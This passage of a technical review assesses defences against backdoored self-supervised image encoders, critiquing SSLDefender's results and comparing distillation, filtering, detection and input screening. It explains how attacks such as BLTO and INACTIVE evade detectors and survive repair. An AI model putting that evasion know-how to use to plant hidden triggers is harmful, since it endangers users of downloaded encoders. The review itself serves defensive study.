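| SSLDefender, Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | Poisoned encoder | Sets of clean features, and an unlearning term with a recovered trigger | 5% |

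## How strong is the evidence for distillation-guided unlearning?

Zhang and colleagues tested SSLDefender in 36 settings and report an attack success rate (ASR) below 9 per cent in every one, usually with little loss of accuracy. The results are strong if they are right, but several of the published numbers can't be correct, and nobody else seems to have repeated the tests.

### Main results

The 36 settings combine four attacks, three pre-training methods (SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL) and three datasets (CIFAR10, STL10 and one that the paper calls Tiny-ImageNet). The name Tiny-ImageNet is probably wrong, because the paper lists 128,116 training images in 100 classes at 224 × 224 pixels. That fits ImageNet-100, whereas Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images.

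Each row below averages the nine settings for one attack, except for the last column.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Average loss of accuracy | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 31.2% | 5.3% | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| PoisonedEncoder | 33.6% | 4.1% | 1.2 points | 8.0 points |
| CorruptEncoder | 41.7% | 1.5% | 3.5 points | 10.4 points |
| BadEncoder | 98.1% | 1.7% | 1.2 points | 6.0 points |

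BadEncoder was by far the strongest attack, but SSLDefender removed nearly all of its effect. Zhang and colleagues think such an aggressive change to the encoder is fragile, so a few clean samples can undo it. Trigger recovery may also find a strong backdoor more easily because the features of triggered images are so similar.

The change in accuracy varied much more than the attack success rate. On CIFAR10, accuracy rose from 83.20 to 84.08 per cent with BYOL under BadEncoder, but fell from 74.76 to 64.36 per cent with MoCo under CorruptEncoder. The average loss was 3.2 points for MoCo, 1.4 for SimCLR and 0.8 for BYOL. The paper describes the decrease as slight, which is fair for the overall average of 1.8 points but not for the five settings that lost 6 points or more.

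In a second test, the classifiers worked on datasets other than the one used for pre-training. All the encoders contained BadEncoder backdoors, and the ImageNet and CLIP encoders were poisoned versions that BadEncoder's creators had published.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 77.58% | 77.54% | 99.97% | 3.06% |
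| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 71.22% | 64.96% | 98.87% | 5.97% |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 82.00% | 79.58% | 98.80% | 0.63% |
| ImageNet | STL10 | 95.55% | 96.10% | 99.99% | 1.61% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 73.99% | 68.09% | 99.88% | 4.31% |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 77.27% | 77.44% | 99.08% | 1.52% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 96.56% | 89.62% | 99.85% | 1.53% |
| CLIP | SVHN | 70.94% | 67.02% | 99.99% | 2.03% |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 82.44% | 74.71% | 99.35% | 0.57% |

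CLIP lost an average of 6.2 points. A small clean set can cover only a little of what CLIP learned from its much larger training data, so matching the teacher on that set may preserve less of that knowledge. CLIP is also the most similar of the three to the large encoders that people download, so its losses may be a better guide to what happens in practice than the CIFAR10 results.

The paper doesn't report the ASR of a clean encoder, which makes the lowest figures hard to interpret. In the BadEncoder results near the start, a clean CIFAR10 encoder had an ASR of 37.53 per cent on SVHN, while SSLDefender's repaired encoder had one of 5.97 per cent. Unlearning might make an encoder less sensitive to pasted patterns than one that never had a backdoor. A different trigger, target class or way of calculating ASR could also explain the gap.

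### Comparison with other defences

Zhang and colleagues adapted four defences designed for supervised classifiers to BYOL encoders. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) were mentioned earlier. The fourth, Neural Cleanse, recovers a trigger and disables the neurons that react to it most. The table shows results averaged over four attacks on three datasets.

| Defence | Accuracy | ASR |
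|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 53.6% | 11.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 62.9% | 10.2% |
| NAD | 63.0% | 4.6% |
| SSLDefender | 75.9% | 2.6% |

NAD's average ASR was only 2 points higher than SSLDefender's, and on STL10 NAD had the lower ASR against three of the four attacks. SSLDefender's main advantage is therefore accuracy, and the size of that advantage depends on how well the researchers tuned the other defences.

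The fine-tuning results suggest that the baselines could have been tuned better. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR10 encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor and tested it on the same three tasks, but their encoder lost far less accuracy.

| Downstream task | Han and colleagues: before | After fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues: before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 76.18% | 68.86% | 77.58% | 61.78% |
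| SVHN | 69.32% | 56.99% | 71.22% | 49.25% |
| GTSRB | 82.27% | 78.25% | 82.00% | 44.78% |

The average loss was 7.9 points for Han and colleagues and 25.0 for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' harsher fine-tuning also removed more of the backdoor, leaving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 8.3 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for Han and colleagues. The two teams may have used different pre-training methods, learning rates, numbers of epochs or amounts of clean data.

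On these three tasks, SSLDefender lost 2.9 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 3.2 per cent. If results from different encoders are comparable, it would still beat Han and colleagues' fine-tuning on both measures, but its advantage in accuracy would shrink from 22 points to 5.

### The teacher puzzle

The fine-tuning results also make it unclear why SSLDefender's student is so accurate. On the BYOL encoder that BadEncoder had poisoned, fine-tuning alone lowered CIFAR10 accuracy from 83.20 to 50.17 per cent. SSLDefender's teacher is also a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned encoder, and the clean-matching term trains the student to resemble it. If the teacher is only about 50 per cent accurate, a student that matches it closely should be little better, but the student's accuracy was 84.08 per cent.

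Zhang and colleagues don't report the teacher's accuracy, so there are several possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the teacher was fine-tuned more gently than the baseline. The test of the separate loss terms supports this, since a student trained only to match the teacher lost less than 2 points under BadEncoder, although that encoder used SimCLR. If so, the gently tuned teacher should have been the baseline. It might already be accurate and have a fairly low attack success rate, in which case the rest of SSLDefender would add less than the published comparison suggests.

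Another possibility is that the teacher was poor and the student didn't follow it closely. The student started at 83.20 per cent accuracy and trained at a low learning rate, so it could have kept most of its original features. But then the clean-matching term would have done little to protect accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy of about 7 points when Zhang and colleagues removed that term from the BadEncoder repair.

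A third possible explanation is that the teacher prevents the student's features from collapsing without needing to be accurate about any particular image. The sliced Wasserstein distance allows this because it compares whole sets of features, so a teacher can confuse individual images without passing on its mistakes.

Knowing the teacher's accuracy would help to separate these explanations. A value near 84 per cent would support gentler fine-tuning as the explanation, and a value near 50 would leave the other two possible. Measuring the distance between the student's and the teacher's features for each image would then show whether the student had matched the teacher's features only as a set, and not for each image. NAD's students also outperformed poor teachers, but they learned from correct labels, which SSLDefender's student doesn't have.

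### Clean data from the test set

SSLDefender takes its clean set from the test set, but the size of the clean set is unclear. The stated 5 per cent could mean 500 images, if it is 5 per cent of CIFAR10's test set, or 2,500, if it is 5 per cent of the training set. The timings don't settle which, because each epoch includes some fixed overhead. One epoch of retraining on 50,000 images took 16.0 seconds. If time scales with the number of images, an epoch of fine-tuning should take 0.16 seconds with 500 images and 0.80 with 2,500. It took 0.57 seconds.

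The size matters because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed these images from the test set before measuring accuracy. If they didn't, the encoder had already trained on some of the images in the test. In the worst case, a classifier would label every one of those images correctly. The accuracy a on the remaining images would then follow from

$$0.05 + 0.95\,a = 0.8408 \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx 0.832, \qquad 0.25 + 0.75\,a = 0.8408 \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx 0.788$$

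for 500 and 2,500 of the 10,000 test images. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the encoder never saw the labels. The ASR would hardly change. Even if none of the reused images activated the backdoor, an ASR of 1.89 per cent would correspond to at most 2.5 per cent on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set from 1 to 9 per cent. With 1 per cent, they report an attack success rate of 0.8 per cent for BadEncoder and below 10 per cent for the other attacks. If the percentage refers to the test set, 1 per cent of CIFAR10 is 100 images, less than half of one batch at the stated batch size of 256. A repair that works with so little data would be very useful, but the result needs confirmation.

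The STL10 plots from this test don't help because their axes don't fit the main results for STL10 with BYOL. The accuracy axis runs from 84 to 89 per cent, but the main results are between 73 and 75. The ASR axis stops at 2.2 per cent, but two of the main results are above 6. Both axes match those in the CIFAR10 plots, which the researchers may have inserted twice.

### Clean data from elsewhere

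*DEFUSE* describes clean data from the same distribution as an encoder's training images as typically unavailable in practice. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced part of the clean CIFAR10 data with images from other datasets. As described earlier, accuracy fell most when the replacements were traffic signs. The table gives the ASR.

| Attack | No defence | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
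| SSL-Backdoor | 30.93% | 2.09% | 15.24% | 11.82% | 18.48% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 32.45% | 0.79% | 10.45% | 9.40% | 16.62% |
| CorruptEncoder | 31.91% | 0.96% | 7.76% | 10.29% | 10.03% |
| BadEncoder | 98.99% | 1.89% | 8.21% | 6.22% | 6.60% |

With traffic signs as the clean data, SSLDefender still cut BadEncoder's attack success rate by 93 per cent, but SSL-Backdoor's by only 40 per cent. The paper's text reports only the BadEncoder result with STL10, where the attack success rate was 8.21 per cent and accuracy fell by about 3 points. This makes the method look less dependent on its clean data than the full table does.

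Images similar to CIFAR10's protected accuracy better but didn't consistently help remove the backdoor. STL10's photographs show the same kinds of object as CIFAR10's, yet they left a higher attack success rate than SVHN's house numbers against three of the four attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the CIFAR10 images they replaced. If some remained, a defender with no clean CIFAR10 images could get worse results. They call the need for clean data the "key pain point" of their method and hope to generate the data artificially in future work.

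### Impossible standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues say that they ran each test five times and report the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed. An ASR can't be negative, which limits how large the standard deviation can be when the mean is close to zero. If five runs have a mean of m, their total is 5m. They differ most when one run has the whole 5m and the other four have zero:

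$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{(5m-m)^2 + 4(0-m)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{5}\,m \approx 2.24\,m$$

This limit applies when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by four, one less than the number of runs. Dividing by five gives a smaller limit of 2m. The same argument applies near 100 per cent, with m as the mean's distance from 100. Ten of the 72 ASRs in the main results, including these four, have standard deviations above the larger limit.

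| Setting | Mean ASR | Largest possible deviation | Reported deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder, MoCo, CIFAR10, after defence | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| PoisonedEncoder, SimCLR, CIFAR10, after defence | 1.19 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| CorruptEncoder, SimCLR, CIFAR10, after defence | 0.54 | 1.21 | 2.06 |
| BadEncoder, BYOL, STL10, before defence | 99.98 | 0.04 | 1.34 |

The comparison with other defences also has problems with its standard deviations. It repeats SSLDefender's BYOL results from another table with the same means, but all 24 standard deviations are different. For example, the ASR for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR10 is 2.09 ± 4.18 in one table and 2.09 ± 0.66 in the other. The row for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR10 also has the same twelve deviations, in the same order, as the row for CorruptEncoder on Tiny-ImageNet. Another pair of rows shares a different sequence of twelve.

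Independent measurements could not produce these patterns. The deviations may be leftover placeholders or a mistake made in preparing the tables. The means could still be right, but the paper gives no reliable measure of how much its results vary from run to run. The deviations therefore can't show that the 6.3-point loss under CorruptEncoder, discussed earlier, is too large to be chance. The loss is probably still real, because accuracy fell in eight of the nine CorruptEncoder settings.

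A test on five BYOL encoders poisoned by BadEncoder, with batch sizes from 32 to 512, gives a better idea of how much the results vary. After SSLDefender was applied, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.68 and 1.89 per cent, and accuracy rose or fell by less than 1 point. If these figures are sound, the result for this attack on CIFAR10 is fairly stable.

### Other numbers that don't fit

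The batch-size test also conflicts with the stated settings. The paper gives a batch size of 256, but its main BadEncoder result with BYOL on CIFAR10 is identical to the test result for 128. With 256, accuracy went from 86.52 to 86.51 per cent and the ASR fell to 0.68. Because the main results use the less favourable ASR, this looks like a mistake rather than selective reporting.

The DECREE comparison discussed earlier also has an error, this time in the method's favour, because it pairs results from two different encoders.

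A test on four network designs has a more serious problem with its accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues repaired ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ShuffleNet and MobileNet encoders trained on three datasets, and the highest remaining ASR was 8.36 per cent. However, for each network and dataset, the reported accuracy is the same to two decimal places under all four attacks. Zhang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 67.52 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, while the main results with matching ASRs have accuracies between 84 and 89 per cent. The test therefore provides some evidence that unlearning lowers the ASR in other networks, but none about how it affects their accuracy.

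These errors are in the accepted manuscript, which Zhang and colleagues deposited in Lancaster University's repository. The journal may have corrected some of them in the typeset version.

### Running time

In the earlier comparison, SSLDefender took 174 seconds and retraining took 1,601, but that assumed only 100 epochs of retraining. Han and colleagues pre-trained their encoders for 300 epochs, and retraining for that long would take about 4,800 seconds at the same speed. SSLDefender would take about 620 seconds for its usual 500 epochs of unlearning, so retraining would take nearly eight times as long. SSLDefender needs 3.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is almost as much as retraining (3.3 gigabytes) and about twice as much as fine-tuning.

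For someone who has downloaded an encoder, the ratio matters less than access to the data, because retraining requires the original training set or a good substitute, and they usually have neither.

### Code and replication

As of October 2026, SSLDefender appears to have no public code and no independent replication. Neither the manuscript nor the repository entry links to code. Rebuilding the method from the paper would involve guesswork because of the misprinted formula and missing settings described earlier.

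Han and colleagues have released the code for their study of distillation, but they didn't test SSLDefender. The closest method they tested was MOTH, which left BadEncoder with a much higher attack success rate and lost far more accuracy. But MOTH has no clean-matching term and doesn't use mutual information as SSLDefender does, so its poor results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues.

Researchers could start a replication with BadEncoder on CIFAR10, where the reported effect is largest. They would need to keep the clean set separate from the test images, publish the result of every run, and measure the accuracy and attack success rate of both the teacher and the student.

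## Which backdoors survive distillation?

Most tests of distillation on encoders use BadEncoder or SSL-Backdoor, both of which paste a small patch onto the image. Han and colleagues also tried three newer attacks. Distillation removed most of the effect of two of them but did little against the third, BLTO.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Share of ASR removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.05% | 9.68% | 78% |
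| DRUPE | 76.68% | 11.37% | 85% |
| BLTO | 52.45% | 40.95% | 22% |

CTRL hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, where people can't see it. Tao and colleagues' DRUPE attack keeps the features of triggered images statistically close to those of clean ones. BLTO searches for a faint trigger that still works after the cropping and recolouring used in contrastive training. A clean encoder has an attack success rate of about 10 per cent on a task with ten equal classes, so distillation may have almost removed the CTRL and DRUPE backdoors.

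Han and colleagues describe these attacks as much stronger than earlier ones, but all three started well below BadEncoder's average of 99.17 per cent. The choice of downstream task may explain this for CTRL and BLTO. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025), both attacks rely on downstream images that resemble the pre-training images. Han and colleagues normally use different datasets for the two. (This Zhang leads a different team from SSLDefender's.)

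### Why did BLTO survive?

Han and colleagues think that BLTO's backdoor features are entangled with ordinary image content because the attack optimises the trigger and the features together, so distillation can't keep the content while discarding the backdoor. They suggest that future methods separate the two kinds of feature, but report no experiment that tests their explanation.

The two-weight model from earlier shows what entanglement would mean. Its output was f = wc + vt, so a repair could reduce the trigger's weight v without changing the content weight w. Suppose instead that the trigger works by adding an amount a of ordinary content:

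$$f = w\,(c + a\,t)$$

With w = 1 and a = 4, an image with c = 1 has a feature of 1 when clean and 5 with the trigger. A student that matches a clean teacher perfectly also has w = 1, so it responds to the trigger in the same way. An unlearning term could narrow the gap of 4w only by shrinking w, which would also shrink the clean features and so reduce accuracy.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BLTO, reports tests of three defences on a CIFAR10 encoder. The results are consistent with this account.

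| Defence | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.97% | 90.33% |
| Pruning | 85.12% | 87.57% |
| Adversarial training | 80.26% | 56.87% |
| Distillation on clean data | 89.52% | 81.08% |

Distillation in the style of Saha and colleagues preserved nearly all the accuracy but left most of the backdoor in place. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist harmful changes to its inputs, removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by almost 11 points, though it often lowers accuracy even when there is no backdoor.

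Sun and colleagues also plotted the encoder's features and found that triggered images overlapped with the target class. This is weak evidence of entanglement, since BadEncoder also moves triggered images close to the target class, yet distillation works much better against it. A picture of one trigger is more suggestive because it shows tentacle-like shapes, and the target class was the nautilus, a sea creature with tentacles.

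Making triggered and clean features similar at the encoder's output doesn't seem to be enough for a backdoor to survive distillation. DRUPE does this, but distillation removed most of its effect. Its default trigger is a visible patch that ordinary photographs rarely contain. BLTO may be harder to remove because its trigger resembles image content that the encoder needs to recognise.

If so, an encoder with no backdoor should also respond to the trigger. The noisy-alignment paper's ASRs of 80 to 90 per cent suggest that it does. Sun and colleagues' table gives only about 10 per cent for clean CIFAR10 encoders, but it doesn't specify the trigger.

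The disagreement affects how to read Han and colleagues' result because, if BLTO's triggers fool clean encoders, the remaining 40.95 per cent may not come from a surviving backdoor, in which case no repair aimed only at the backdoor could remove it. Testing the same triggers on a clean encoder of the same design would settle the question, but Han and colleagues report no such test.

### Large triggers

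Han and colleagues varied the size of BadEncoder's trigger from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels. On STL10, they report that distillation completely removed the backdoor for triggers up to 10 × 10, but the largest trigger still had an attack success rate of 36.27 per cent. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, the defence worked at every size.

They think the largest trigger creates a backdoor too strong to remove because it covers about a quarter of the image, or more exactly 22 per cent of a 32 × 32 image. A square that size also hides much of the object, so the classifier would make more mistakes even without a backdoor. But guessing among ten equal classes would produce an ASR of only 10 per cent, which leaves about 26 points of the measured ASR unexplained.

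Some of those points may come from the square's appearance. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the target class on STL10 was truck, and a classifier might mistake a large white square for the side of a truck. A clean encoder's ASR with the same square would show how much of the 36.27 per cent is due to the backdoor.

Han and colleagues attribute the better result on GTSRB to the simplicity of its images. The number of classes may also matter. GTSRB has 43, so a misclassified image is less likely to land in the target class by chance.

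### House numbers

When the student started from the poisoned encoder, BadEncoder kept an ASR of 51.71 per cent on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, far higher than on the other two tasks. Han and colleagues attribute this to the cluttered images, which often show neighbouring digits beside the one to be classified.

Clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of student had an ASR of only 10.80 per cent against SSL-Backdoor on equally cluttered SVHN images.

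Much of the 51.71 per cent probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, because Jia and colleagues' clean encoder already had an ASR of 37.53 per cent on SVHN. The student's starting weights may account for the remaining 14 points or so. With the same fine-tuned teacher, the ASR was 34.95 per cent for a student that started from random weights and 28.53 per cent for one that had a warm-up, both below the clean encoder's figure.

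The baseline also depends on the trigger. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, mostly failed as an encoder backdoor in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, and its ASR on SVHN was 17 to 18 per cent. BadEncoder's white square may have a higher baseline because the images are small and the square can hide part of the digit. A classifier that can't recognise the digit may predict the most common one, which was the target class.

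### Triggers that are hard to recover

SSLDefender can fail in a way that ordinary distillation can't, because it trains the student against a recovered pattern. If that pattern affects the encoder differently from the real trigger, unlearning corrects the wrong response and can leave much of the backdoor in place, as the earlier tests with arbitrary patterns showed.

Zhang and colleagues tested two triggers that should be harder to recover than a patch: random noise and a spectral trigger of the kind CTRL uses. They trained both encoders on CIFAR10.

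| Trigger | Downstream task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | CIFAR10 | 90.83% | 91.72% | 89.79% | 0.62% |
| Spectral | STL10 | 73.50% | 77.52% | 63.28% | 2.84% |
| Random noise | CIFAR10 | 82.41% | 80.28% | 92.17% | 1.04% |
| Random noise | STL10 | 69.40% | 70.95% | 58.76% | 4.41% |

The low attack success rates support the idea that the search only has to match the trigger's effect, since it would probably have failed if it had to reproduce the exact noise.

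The test is small, however, and the paper doesn't say whether the noise was the same on every image. A single recovered pattern can more easily stand in for a fixed trigger than for one that changes with the image, as BLTO's does. Zhang and colleagues didn't test SSLDefender against BLTO.

Zhang and colleagues also report that SSLDefender worked better when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, which fits the earlier suggestion that strong backdoors are easier to recover.

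### Invisible triggers

An invisible trigger isn't necessarily hard to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used several invisible triggers that work well on supervised classifiers in BadEncoder, and most had little effect. WaNet, for example, had an average attack success rate of only 10.93 per cent over six combinations of datasets.

They think contrastive training is responsible. An encoder that learns to ignore changes such as recolouring also tends to ignore triggers that resemble them. They prove that if an encoder perfectly ignores the alterations used in its training, none of those alterations can work as a trigger. Real encoders don't ignore them perfectly, but the result still helps explain the failures.

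A trigger makes a weak backdoor if it resembles changes the encoder ignores, but it is difficult to unlearn if it resembles content the encoder needs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, INACTIVE, to avoid the changes that encoders ignore. Its ASR averaged 99.09 per cent, while accuracy stayed within 1 point of the clean encoder's on average. In a human inspection test, reported in the longer preprint, people misjudged 49.5 per cent of the images, about the rate expected from guessing.

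INACTIVE also evaded the published defences the researchers tried. Beatrix, which looks for unusual features, distinguished clean images from triggered ones with 97.5 per cent accuracy when a CIFAR10 encoder contained BadEncoder, but only 47.6 per cent accuracy for INACTIVE. ASSET, which searches for poisoned training samples, found 7.14 per cent of them. DECREE classified all six poisoned encoders as clean.

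None of the defences tested in the preprint used distillation or repaired the encoder. The preprint assumes that defenders can act only while training or using the downstream classifier. The tests therefore show that INACTIVE is hard to detect, but not whether it would survive distillation.

Like BadEncoder, INACTIVE keeps clean features close to those of the original encoder, so matching the teacher on clean inputs would probably change a student little if it starts from the poisoned weights. A student with random weights should do better, unless the teacher's outputs on clean inputs carry part of the backdoor. SSLDefender's chances are harder to judge because INACTIVE's trigger also changes from image to image. A similar search by DECREE found no suspiciously small pattern, but SSLDefender can use larger ones.

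### Does the pre-training method matter?

How a publisher trained an encoder may also affect whether a repair works. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023) examined a cleaning method for image-text models. The method combines a contrastive loss with a self-supervised one and doesn't use distillation. It was ineffective on models trained with a different, better objective, even after an extensive search for good settings. This held for both 3 million and 6 million training examples.

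Han and colleagues compared pre-training methods and found little difference between them. Distillation reduced BadEncoder's attack success rate from above 99 per cent in all three cases to 24.37 per cent for SimCLR, 26.83 for MoCo v2 and 22.95 for BYOL. The pre-training method may have mattered so little because BadEncoder adds its backdoor after pre-training. The result might not hold for a backdoor that the encoder learned from poisoned data during pre-training.

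### Which assumption fails?

A repair can fail for several reasons, and each breaks a different assumption behind the defence.

| What goes wrong | Assumption it breaks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The student keeps its own backdoor | Training on clean inputs changes the weights that respond to the trigger | BadEncoder on SVHN, with a student that started poisoned |
| The teacher keeps the backdoor | The teacher's outputs are safe to copy | Heavily poisoned BadNets classifiers used as teachers |
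| The recovered pattern misses the trigger | Unlearning one pattern also removes the response to the other | SSLDefender with arbitrary patterns |
| Clean and backdoor features overlap | The student can lose the backdoor and keep its useful features | BLTO |
| The clean set contains the trigger | The trusted images don't activate the backdoor | Contaminated data collected for a downstream task |

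The remedy depends on why the backdoor survives. Starting the student from random weights can help if the student is keeping its own backdoor, but not if every accurate encoder responds to the trigger. If a method searches for the trigger and recovers the wrong pattern, a better search can help.

An example shows how a contaminated clean set makes the matching loss protect the backdoor. Suppose the set contains images A, B and C, with features 0, 1 and 2, and a triggered image D. A teacher that still has the backdoor gives D a feature of 5, although its content would normally produce a feature of 1. A student that has lost the backdoor has the features 0, 1, 2 and 1. Sorting both sets gives a distance of

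$$\sqrt{\frac{(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 + (2-5)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$$

The poisoned student has the same features as the teacher, so the distance between them is zero. Training on this loss would favour the poisoned student over the repaired one.

If the teacher gave D its normal feature of 1, the repaired student's distance would be zero instead. SSLDefender's unlearning term also offers some protection, because the uncontaminated images still train the student to ignore the recovered pattern. The remaining protection would depend on the number of contaminated images and the weights of the two terms.

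Some backdoors may have no recoverable trigger at the time of the repair. Jin and colleagues' attack, for example, stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder. If the trigger barely changes the features before fine-tuning, a search for patterns that give different images similar features may miss it. The defender could also measure a low ASR after the repair, even with the real trigger, and still deliver an encoder that becomes dangerous when someone fine-tunes it for a new task.

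## When would filtering, detection or input screening serve better?

Distillation suits a defender who has an encoder's weights and some clean images but not its training data. Someone who trained the encoder can delete the poisoned images and train again. Someone choosing among published encoders can test them and reject the suspicious ones. A customer who only sends images to an encoder on another company's server can't change the encoder, but can check the features it returns.

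### Filtering the training data

PatchSearch, a filtering method from Tejankar and colleagues, starts with an encoder trained on the full, possibly poisoned dataset. It relies on that encoder placing images with the trigger close together.

1. The program groups the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
2. For a given image, it finds the 60 × 60 pixel patch that did most to put the image in its cluster. It does this with Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image influenced a network's output.
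3. It pastes the patch onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. This count is the image's poison score. An ordinary patch of fur or sky should move few images, and a trigger should move many.
4. It scores two images per cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain.
5. It trains a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring patches, then deletes every training image that the classifier marks as poisoned.

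The fourth step saves most of the work. The number of images scored is about

$$2{,}000\,(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = \frac{2{,}000}{1 - 0.75} = 8{,}000$$

or 6 per cent of ImageNet-100.

In a test with BYOL and roughly 650 poisoned images, PatchSearch deleted about 1,115 images, including 98 per cent of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.7 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent without the defence, and accuracy was almost unchanged.

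A filter has to find nearly all the poisoned images to be useful. *DEFUSE* reports that, in one test, PatchSearch found only 23.1 per cent of them without its final classifier. The retrained encoder had an ASR of 58.1 per cent, slightly higher than the 51.2 per cent with no filtering. With the classifier, PatchSearch found 98.3 per cent of the poisoned images and the ASR was 0.9 per cent.

The main drawback of filtering is that it requires a second pre-training run, and sometimes a third. Tejankar and colleagues found that the backdoor in their small MoCo v2 encoders was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so they trained a larger, more easily poisoned encoder for the search. They don't report running times. Retraining is practical for a CIFAR10 encoder but may be impractical for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

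Filtering an unpoisoned dataset does little harm. PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 clean images from one, and accuracy fell only slightly. A more serious limit is that PatchSearch relies on the trigger being a patch smaller than the objects in the images, so it has no patch to cut out when the trigger covers the whole image, as CTRL's does.

### Filtering compared with distillation

Tejankar and colleagues also compare PatchSearch with Saha and colleagues' distillation defence, using the same attack and type of encoder. With PatchSearch, the encoder reached 49.4 per cent accuracy without any trusted data, 5 to 17 points above the distilled students described earlier. The trigger added 10 false positives, compared with 3 to 13 after distillation. Filtering therefore gave much higher accuracy and removed the backdoor about as well.

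The filtered encoder made more errors than a clean encoder on images without the trigger. Classifiers using it wrongly assigned 40 of these images to the target class, compared with 23 for the clean encoder. In this test, the attacker had put the trigger on every training image of the target class, so filtering out the poisoned images removed almost the whole class. The encoder may therefore have learned that class poorly.

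The comparison covers one attack and an early form of distillation, and the distillation figures come from the earlier paper rather than a new run. It still gives someone who has the training data a good reason to try filtering first.

### Testing a downloaded encoder

DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, classifies an encoder as poisoned if a very small pattern can make the encoder produce similar features for different images. The defender can then reject the encoder, but DECREE does not repair it.

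DECREE's test works well against BadEncoder. However, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) report in *SSL-Cleanse* that it is only about 50 per cent accurate on encoders that learned a backdoor from poisoned data, which is no better than guessing when half the encoders are poisoned. They explain that the triggers in these attacks don't consistently give images of different objects similar features. SSLDefender searches with the same measure of similarity, yet Zhang and colleagues report low attack success rates when it is used against these attacks. It is unclear why its search would work better than DECREE's.

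SSL-Cleanse detects and repairs poisoned encoders rather than filtering training data. The defender needs only the encoder and some unlabelled images. The detector groups these images into clusters, which take the place of classes. For each cluster, it recovers the smallest pattern that gives other images features like those in the cluster. It also searches for the faintest such pattern, to catch triggers spread across the whole image.

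An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. If x lists the pattern sizes for all clusters, the anomaly index of cluster i is

$$M_i = \frac{|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}\big(|x - \mathrm{median}(x)|\big)}$$

and the detector reports a backdoor if a small pattern has an index above 2. With sizes of 100, 110, 90, 105 and 20, the median is 100 and the median deviation from it is 10. The last pattern's index is 80/14.8, or about 5.4, so the detector would flag the encoder.

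Zheng and colleagues tested 600 poisoned and 600 clean encoders. Their results imply that the detector caught 450 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 74 of the clean ones. If only one published encoder in a hundred were poisoned, about 94 per cent of the alarms would be false. A false alarm does little harm when the defender can easily download a different encoder. Missing a quarter of the poisoned encoders is more worrying, because a defender who trusts the detector would deploy them unrepaired.

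The repair in SSL-Cleanse is a form of distillation. The frozen poisoned encoder is the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. SSL-Cleanse makes two altered views of each clean image, gives one to each network, and adds a recovered trigger to the student's view half the time. Training then brings the student's features closer to the teacher's features for the view without a trigger.

This single comparison serves the purpose of both terms in SSLDefender's loss and pairs the features image by image. In 12 combinations of dataset, pre-training method and attack, it left the ASR below 2 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points on average. These results support the idea that a poisoned teacher can be good enough if another part of the training removes the backdoor. However, the tests cover only SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, not BadEncoder.

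For ImageNet-100, detection took about 20 minutes and repair about 7 on two graphics cards. The detector used 10 per cent of the training data, or roughly 12,700 images.

### Comparing features with trusted encoders

Screening leaves the encoder unchanged and checks each input when it arrives. The Platonic Defense, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the fact that independently trained encoders tend to map the same pairs of images to similar features. A poisoned encoder may give a triggered photograph of a dog the features of a truck, while trusted encoders without the backdoor still give it the features of a dog.

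The defence normally uses two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. A small transformer learns whether the suspect encoder's features and the trusted encoders' features come from the same image. For each matched example, the training program makes four mismatched ones by combining features from different images, so the defender needs no triggered images. If h_s and h_k are the processed features of the suspect encoder and the k-th of K trusted encoders, the estimated probability of a match is

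$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}, \qquad a = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

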